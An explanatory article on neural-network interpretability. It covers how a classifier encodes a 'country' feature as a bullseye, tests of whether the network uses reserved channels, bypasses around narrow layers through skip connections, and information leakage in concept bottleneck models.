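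The bullseye was already present before the ReLU, where classifying texts by their distance from its centre gave an accuracy of 0.931, compared with 0.948 after it. A two-dimensional plot made just before the ReLU would therefore also show one class inside the other, even though a flat boundary in 64 dimensions separates them well. Similarly, once a third coordinate moved the previous section's disc and ring apart, a flat boundary could separate them, though they still looked nested in two dimensions. A nested plot is evidence of a nonlinear representation only when linear probes on the whole layer also fail.

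The next layer makes country linear again. The prize-winner examined that layer's 16 most important units for country and found that each is inactive on one side of a line across the plane and grows more active with distance beyond it. The active sides face outwards in different directions, so the sum of the units roughly measures distance from the centre. In the simplified arrangement, two such units would be enough. With x as the food position, ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(−x − 3) is 0 for every country text and 1 for every other text.

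It is less clear why the network has this arrangement. The solver who found the food axis saw it as superposition, caused by a shortage of free directions. That seems unlikely in a layer with 64 units and eight features, especially when 53 of the units are almost always zero. The prize-winner suspected that the designers had trained the network to defeat linear probes at this layer. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature*, an entry that reserved three units for a sphere or a helix, gives some support for this. Its creator trained such networks on the eight labels alone, and a linear probe could still read country almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999), so ordinary training on this task evidently does not have to hide country from linear probes.

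### Whether the network uses the plane

To test whether the classifier uses the directions the probe found, the prize-winner edited the activations and ran the rest of the original network on them. The edits changed each activation's position in the plane and left its component in the other 62 dimensions unchanged.

When the prize-winner placed activations at points across the plane, the network predicted a country inside an elliptical region around the centre and no country outside it. This favours the bullseye over a rule based only on the food axis. Under that rule, the country region would be an unbounded strip, and a point far up the vertical axis of the simplified arrangement would still count as mentioning a country. Real texts may never produce such points, which would explain why the two rules score so similarly on real data. The ellipse also means that distance in the corrected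 plot only approximates what the network computes.

Next, the prize-winner moved each text's activation towards or away from the centre without changing its direction:

| Edit | Country predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Texts without a country, moved inwards | 82.1% |
| Texts with a country, moved outwards | 99.2% |

The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. This is strong evidence that the network uses distance from the centre to predict country and hardly uses it for the other predictions. The inward edits may have failed more often because they had to land inside a limited region, whereas any outward edit that is long enough leaves it.

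In a third test, the prize-winner replaced each text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on country fell to 0.501, while the other features lost at most about two percentage points. The prize-winner concluded that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane, which goes slightly too far. The average position is probably near the centre, where the network predicts a country, and that prediction would be right for about half the texts. The test shows that the other 62 dimensions could not override that prediction, but they might still hold a weaker copy of country. Training a nonlinear probe on those dimensions alone would check this.

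The same test shows that a coloured plot can mislead readers about where a network gets its information. Food and sentiment are easy to read from direction in the plane, but erasing every text's position there barely affected the network's prediction of either, so it must be able to get both from elsewhere.

### How much the plane depends on the probe

The plotted plane came from the most accurate of several bottleneck probes trained from different random seeds. To compare the probes' planes with the one the classifier uses, the prize-winner calculated the gradient of the country output for each text. This gradient is a list of 64 numbers that gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the output most. Calculating it requires neither a probe nor the correct labels. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the classifier's sensitivity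 to country is almost entirely confined to a plane.

The plotted plane and the gradient plane overlapped by 0.757, on a scale where 1 means identical planes and random planes score about 0.18. The best probes scored between 0.68 and 0.76, but weaker ones scored about 0.33. According to the prize-winner, the weaker probes gave tilted views that contained only part of the signal. Someone who trained a single probe might have plotted one of these tilted views and described a different shape.

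An overlap of 0.757 is also further from a perfect match than it sounds. The chance value of 0.18 equals the square root of the average squared cosine between two random planes in 64 dimensions. If the prize-winner used this measure, an overlap of 0.757 means that about 57% of the squared length of a typical arrow in one plane lies in the other.

The chance level depends on how many dimensions are available. Because 53 units are almost always at zero, the activations vary mainly in 11 dimensions, and random planes confined to those would overlap by about 0.43. Against that level, the weaker probes would be no better than chance and the best ones less impressive. But the measured overlap could also be too low, because two planes can differ along units that are always zero without affecting the results on real texts. A comparison restricted to the 11 active units would show which effect matters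 more.

The fitted view showed that two directions are enough to predict country and that distance from a centre is a good rule for doing so. The prize-winner needed other evidence that the classifier follows a similar rule, because the probe's accuracy could not establish this. The edits changed the network's answers in the predicted direction, and the gradients identified a plane without any probe. The narrow layer was part of the probe, so it made the arrangement visible but did not create it.

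## Reserved channels that the network can go around

The BlueDot prize-winner looked for a shape in a network that was already trained. In July 2026, another entrant chose a shape first and then trained a new network to contain it. The new network has the same five layers as the puzzle's original, but it reserves three of the 64 units in the third layer for a code on a sphere or a helix and leaves the other 61 free. After training, the network contained almost exactly the intended arrangement but did not use it to make its predictions.

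### How the reserved code works

The earlier layers compute three unrestricted numbers for each text, and a fixed formula converts these numbers into a point. For the sphere, the numbers determine a longitude, a height and a distance from the centre. For the helix, they determine a position along a coiled curve, an angle around that curve and a distance from it, so the possible points fill a tube.

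The creator wanted texts that mention a country to lie near an inner radius and other texts near an outer one, with both classes spread over the whole shape. The class means would then be nearly the same, as in the bullseye. But the later layers receive all 64 units, and the design does not force them to use the reserved three.

Three measurements track what happened to the code:

- **Readability** is the AUC for country when each text's score depends only on whether its code is closer to the inner or the outer radius. A value below 0.5 means that country texts tend to lie further out.
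- **Coverage** measures how evenly the codes fill eight segments of longitude on the sphere, or 24 sections along the helix. A perfectly even spread scores 1. On the sphere, this ignores height, so a ring around the equator would also score 1.
- **Output shift** is a causal test. The creator replaced the codes with points from the country part of the shape, then with points from the other part, and compared the average country scores. The 61 free units kept their values.

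The network converts the country score into a probability, with a score of 0 corresponding to 50%. Near 0, a shift of 0.02 in the score changes the probability by about half a percentage point. A shift of 3 could take it from 18% to 82%.

### What each stage of training changed

The creator began with the fixed formula alone and trained the network only on its eight labels. A second version added a loss that spread the codes over the shape, and a third replaced that loss with others that gave each class its own part of the shape.

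| Shape and training | Average AUC on the eight labels | Readability | Coverage | Output shift | AUC for country from the 61 free units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, formula only | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.797 | 0.02 | 0.9996 |
| Sphere, codes spread out | 0.997 | 0.56 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.9981 |
| Sphere, classes placed | 0.996 | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| Helix, formula only | 0.996 | 0.12 | 0.656 | 0.04 | 0.9997 |
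| Helix, codes spread out | 0.998 | 0.31 | 0.994 | 0.04 | 0.9994 |
| Helix, classes placed | 0.995 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.04 | 0.9996 |

With the formula alone, readability was 0.20 and 0.12, which means the code held a good deal of information about country, but the wrong way round, with country texts further from the centre. The output shift is harder to interpret at this stage. It averages over replacement codes in every direction from the centre, so it could be small even if the network used a code's direction, instead of its radius, to detect country. The small shifts show only that the later layers did not use the code as planned.

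The loss in the second version matches each code to a different target point on the shape and penalises the distance between them. Suppose the targets are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the penalty is the squared distance. Four codes at 0 give a loss of 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the loss is zero only when there is a code at every target. The matching does not depend on class, so it filled both shapes without moving country texts to the inside.

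In the third version, the creator matched the two classes separately and added losses that drew each code towards its class's radius. The code now separated the classes almost perfectly, but the output shift stayed at 0.02 and 0.04. Both classes covered the shape almost evenly, so little except the radius distinguished their codes, and the later layers hardly responded to the radius. Those layers must have got their information about country almost entirely from the free units, which carried it throughout.

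The shape losses could not have changed this directly, because they depend only on where the codes lie, which the weights of the later layers do not affect. Only the loss on the eight labels could train those layers to use the code, and its effect weakens as the predictions become more certain. For a country text to which the network gives probability p, the loss is −ln p, and raising the score lowers it at a rate of 1 − p. At p = 0.999, this rate is 500 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Once the free units make the predictions nearly certain, a second source of the same information can reduce the loss very little.

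Further training made the later layers use the code, with output shifts of 3.08 for the sphere and 1.90 for the helix, but the average AUC fell to 0.980 and 0.974, respectively.

### Present or used

A shape is present if the codes form it and the class can be read from their positions in it. The network uses the shape if moving a code within it changes the output as expected from the shape. In the third version, the added losses put country texts on an inner sphere and the rest on an outer one. A plot of the reserved units would have shown this shape, but the network hardly used it.

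Plotting or probing the code cannot detect this failure, because neither involves running the later layers. The problem is smaller in a full bottleneck, where the later layers may ignore part of the code but receive no information that bypasses it.

### Skip connections around a narrow layer

A skip connection can let information bypass a layer that looks like a full bottleneck. Suppose part of a network takes a list x of 512 numbers, reduces it to three with a linear map W, and expands the result to 512 again with a linear map D. The output DWx varies in at most three independent directions. A skip connection adds x to this, so the output becomes x + DWx. W erases at least 509 independent directions, and if two inputs differ only along those, the difference now reaches the next layer unchanged. The three units therefore show what this part of the network adds to x, but later layers also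 receive x itself.

If an autoencoder had a skip connection from the input straight to the output, the decoder could output zero for every code and the reconstruction would still be perfect. The loss would then not constrain the code, and any pattern in a plot of the code might be left over from the initial weights.

Ren and Lim's residual networks did not have this problem in the same way, because every layer had three units and the plots showed the sum after each skip connection.

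### Units with names

Concept bottleneck models use narrow layers for explanation. Each unit is meant to represent a concept that people named in advance, and the rest of the model predicts a label from those units. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of grading arthritis from an X-ray using concepts such as bone spurs. If the model wrongly predicts a bone spur, a doctor can correct that unit and see how the grade changes.

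In the basic design, the image affects the prediction only through these units. But a unit can still carry information besides its named concept, which researchers call leakage. This happens easily because the concept may be just a yes or a no, while the unit holds a number with many decimals.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave an early demonstration with MNIST digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network with two concept units, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the concept labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted this from the two units with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

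The researchers had trained the concept units before introducing the odd-or-even task, so the information in those units could not have come from training on that task. The information came from small differences between the units' outputs. An image that looks slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being one, even if that probability is always low. The "is a 4" unit had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone could be used to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

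*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by subtracting the best accuracy possible with the true concepts from the model's accuracy. For the digits, the difference is 19 percentage points. The paper exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed the limit because they have another source of information.

### Correct concepts that the model misuses

Although accuracy can reveal leakage, two models with the same accuracy can leak different amounts. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the concept units' outputs with the true values, 0 or 1. One model still predicted labels as accurately as a final part trained on true concepts,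 but the other fell 67 percentage points short.

This can happen if a unit outputs 0.6 for some images and 0.9 for others. Both values count as "present", so the concept is correct each time, but the later layers may rely on the difference between them, which is lost when both are set to 1. Replacing the values showed that the sphere network's later layers hardly responded to the intended code, while this model's later layers depended on the units for more than the named concepts.

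The model that failed had been trained with a tenth as much weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Parisini and colleagues found more generally that increasing this weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Rounding the concept units' outputs to 0 or 1 and training the final part on the true concepts prevents this kind of leakage, because the final part never learns to use the values in between. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about a digit.

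To measure leakage more directly, Parisini and colleagues estimate how many bits of information each unit carries about the label, subtract the number the true concept carries, and divide by the label's total uncertainty. In tests on eight versions of their datasets, this score, averaged over the concepts, correlated with the accuracy lost under replacement at between 0.49 and 0.84. It was a better guide to that loss than an earlier leakage score on all eight.

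### Named units beside free ones

Some designers add a bypass deliberately, because their list of concepts leaves out information the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested a model with 22 named units and 500 free ones on CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled by species. With ordinary training, correcting the named units did not improve the model's species predictions. As in the sphere network, the concepts were present but the later layers made little use of them.

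The remedy was an extra loss on the species predictions that the model makes when all 22 named units are set to their true values. Unlike the shape losses, this one depends on the weights of the later layers, so it can train those layers to use the named units. After this training, correcting concepts did improve the predictions.

| Model | Species accuracy | Average AUC for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
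| 22 named units, no bypass | 47.6% | 93.9% |
| 22 named and 500 free units, with the extra loss | 73.3% | 93.7% |

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units had the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss. Two copies of the model without a bypass, trained from different random starting weights, shared slightly more than 4.3. The overlap between the two models is good evidence that the named units mattered in both, but it doesn't show that they determined most predictions. Many small weights on the 500 free units can add up to a large effect, and those units presumably account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy.

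In another test, making the later layers use certain units also changed what those units contained. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and applied the extra loss to them, without training them to predict the concepts. Each unit still came to indicate its assigned concept, with an average AUC of 80.8%. This is probably because once the later layers can read a concept from a particular unit, the earlier layers can supply it most simply through that unit.

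These results depend partly on the quality of the concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers and found that 72 had used CUB, whose labels it describes as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Free units may therefore make up for poor labels as well as for missing concepts. The paper proposes artificial datasets, such as pictures of robots whose type follows a known rule, in which researchers can vary these problems separately.

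Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. If its "tumour grade" unit also carries signs that the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models need such extra information when the concepts are incomplete, and considers it harmless if it survives corrections and the later layers still respond to the named concepts. The bird model nearly meets those conditions, but its named units explain only part of each prediction. A user who corrects the concepts can get a better answer but cannot tell how much of it came from the 500 unnamed units.
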